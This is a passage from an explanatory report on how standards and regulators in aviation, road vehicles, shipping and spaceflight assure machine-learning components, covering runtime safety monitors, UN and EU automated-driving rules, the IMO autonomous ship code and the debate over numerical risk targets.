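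F3269 addresses the first point with the input manager and the option of several monitors that use different methods and measurements. These help against faults that leave a trace, such as a frozen position signal, but much less when a camera network misses a power line, because the network's output then looks normal. A monitor that depended on that network would need perception verified to the same strict level as the monitor itself, and monitors are used because that verification is difficult.

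The approach therefore works best for hazards that simple sensors can measure. In an example from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone flies low over unpopulated land. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the monitor ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. This requires reliable position data but no camera.

To check that a monitor's rules are complete and correct, F3269 relies on the safety assessment that aircraft designers carry out anyway. The rules are short enough for a reviewer to read in full, but the reviewer can still overlook a missing or mistaken one, as happened with an Airbus A300 whose monitor blanked the pilots' instruments exactly as specified. An example in the standard, contributed by an FAA software specialist, adds the pilot as a second backup who can disconnect a machine-learning autopilot or take over the controls. A pilot can respond to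 a danger that the rules don't cover, but many unmanned aircraft have no one in a position to react in time.

### Aviation

The numerical limits on catastrophic failures apply to an aircraft's systems whatever technology they use. There is still no agreement on which development evidence regulators should accept for a learned component.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint guideline, designated ARP6983 and ED-324, for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. Their presentation for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the guideline as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, the method that produced the controllers on Astrobee and InnoCube, is due in June 2027.

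The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, the agency had not yet answered the public comments, and that a second proposal will adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's latest concept paper, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present, but it is non-binding guidance.

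The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI keeps the existing approval system and extends it step by step, starting with uses where a failure does less harm. It treats "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, separately from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Approval based on tests of one version suits learned AI far better than learning AI.

### Road vehicles

Three voluntary standards cover different parts of the problem. ISO 21448 (2022) concerns harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example when a working camera system fails to recognise an overturned truck. Developers search for such situations and set their own acceptance criteria, which may be numerical. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds steps for AI components, including selecting training data and arguing that the component is safe enough. UL 4600 lists what a complete safety case must address and requires an independent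 assessment, but leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that an automated vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and that manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer submits a safety case and runs a safety management system, instead of following fixed test procedures. The relevant authority can review the safety case. The vehicle must also record safety data, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring its performance.

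The UN rules for self-driving cars come in two versions. The first is a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The second is a technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States, and it takes effect only when a country writes it into national law. UN News expected entry into force within about a month, but CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the UN working party gave January 2027. The later date fits the procedure for the first version, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July and they have six months to object.

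A competent and careful driver is safer than the average driver, but accident statistics do not cover such drivers separately, so the manufacturer and the authority have to agree on how safely one would drive.

The EU already had rules for fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. It also gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, about a third of the US road death rate calculated earlier, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. In the United States, according to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA began collecting comments in July 2026 on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

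### Ships and spacecraft

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), aims for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". The company seeking approval and the ship's flag state agree on how to evaluate whether the ship meets that level.

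Much of the code resembles a runtime safety argument. A ship's autonomous systems should detect whether they are within their operating domain. If the ship as a whole leaves the conditions it can handle, it should enter a predefined fallback state. The risk assessment may call for several independent fallback states, and it should also cover events that affect more than one system at once, including common-cause failures. If a change in the operation affects the original assumptions, the company repeats the relevant part of the assessment.

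Under the IMO's safety code for autonomous ships, software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes", a principle that will be hard for a learned controller to meet. The code also keeps a human master responsible for every ship, with the means to intervene. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would apply from January 2032.

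Space agencies set numerical limits for some outcomes without prescribing the technology used to meet them. NASA required the companies that carry astronauts to the space station to keep the estimated probability of losing the crew to no more than 1 in 270 per mission. For spacecraft that fall back to Earth, American and European practice limits the chance of killing or injuring someone on the ground to 1 in 10,000. Neither limit comes with a method for assessing a neural network. The European space standards organisation published a handbook on machine learning in 2024, but its advice is not binding.

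| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it mainly sets |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system safety rules | In force | Number |
| ASTM F3269 | Published, voluntary | Process and system design |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Process |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposed | Process |
| FAA roadmap | Published plan | Process, within existing rules |
| ISO 21448 | Published, voluntary | Process, with targets chosen by the developer |
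| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | Process and argument |
| UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | Argument |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted; regulation expected to apply from January 2027 | Argument and process |
| EU rules on automated vehicles | In force | Process, with an indicative number |
| IMO code | In effect, voluntary | Process |
| Space agency limits on crew loss and re-entry | In force | Number |

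### Whether to require a numerical claim

The UN drafters decided against a numerical pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft as avoiding a single "bright-line" measure of performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests. Waymo's safety researchers also avoid relying on a single number. Phil Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that a low crash rate does not excuse negligent driving or a shift of risk onto pedestrians.

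Requiring manufacturers to prove a figure such as the EU's indicative one before release also raises a practical objection, which goes back to Littlewood and Strigini's work on the limits of testing. To demonstrate that figure by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. Manufacturers would therefore rely on assumptions, and could choose the ones that gave the required answer.

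Other researchers still want to quantify the risk. He, Fan and colleagues propose that developers prove that the residual risk is below a set threshold, and Kodiak calculates expected collision rates for its trucks. Experts can use a numerical target to settle questions that a phrase like "competent driver" leaves open. Suppose one expert thinks the shuttle's monitor and backup must stop 99% of deadly commands and another thinks 99.9%. If the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the second is right, because at 99% the total would be 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

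Most of the objections apply to requiring a manufacturer to prove a number before release. They have less force if the manufacturer must instead state the number and then keep testing it. The manufacturer would publish its estimate with the uncertainty and assumptions, and the regulator would limit the size of the fleet until the record supported a larger one. Bishop and colleagues' "confidence horizon" is a way to calculate such limits. The UN rules may move partly in this direction, since the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* includes safety performance indicators for vehicles in service. Indicators are a real test only if the manufacturer sets the thresholds before the data arrive, because afterwards it can pick thresholds that its fleet has already met.
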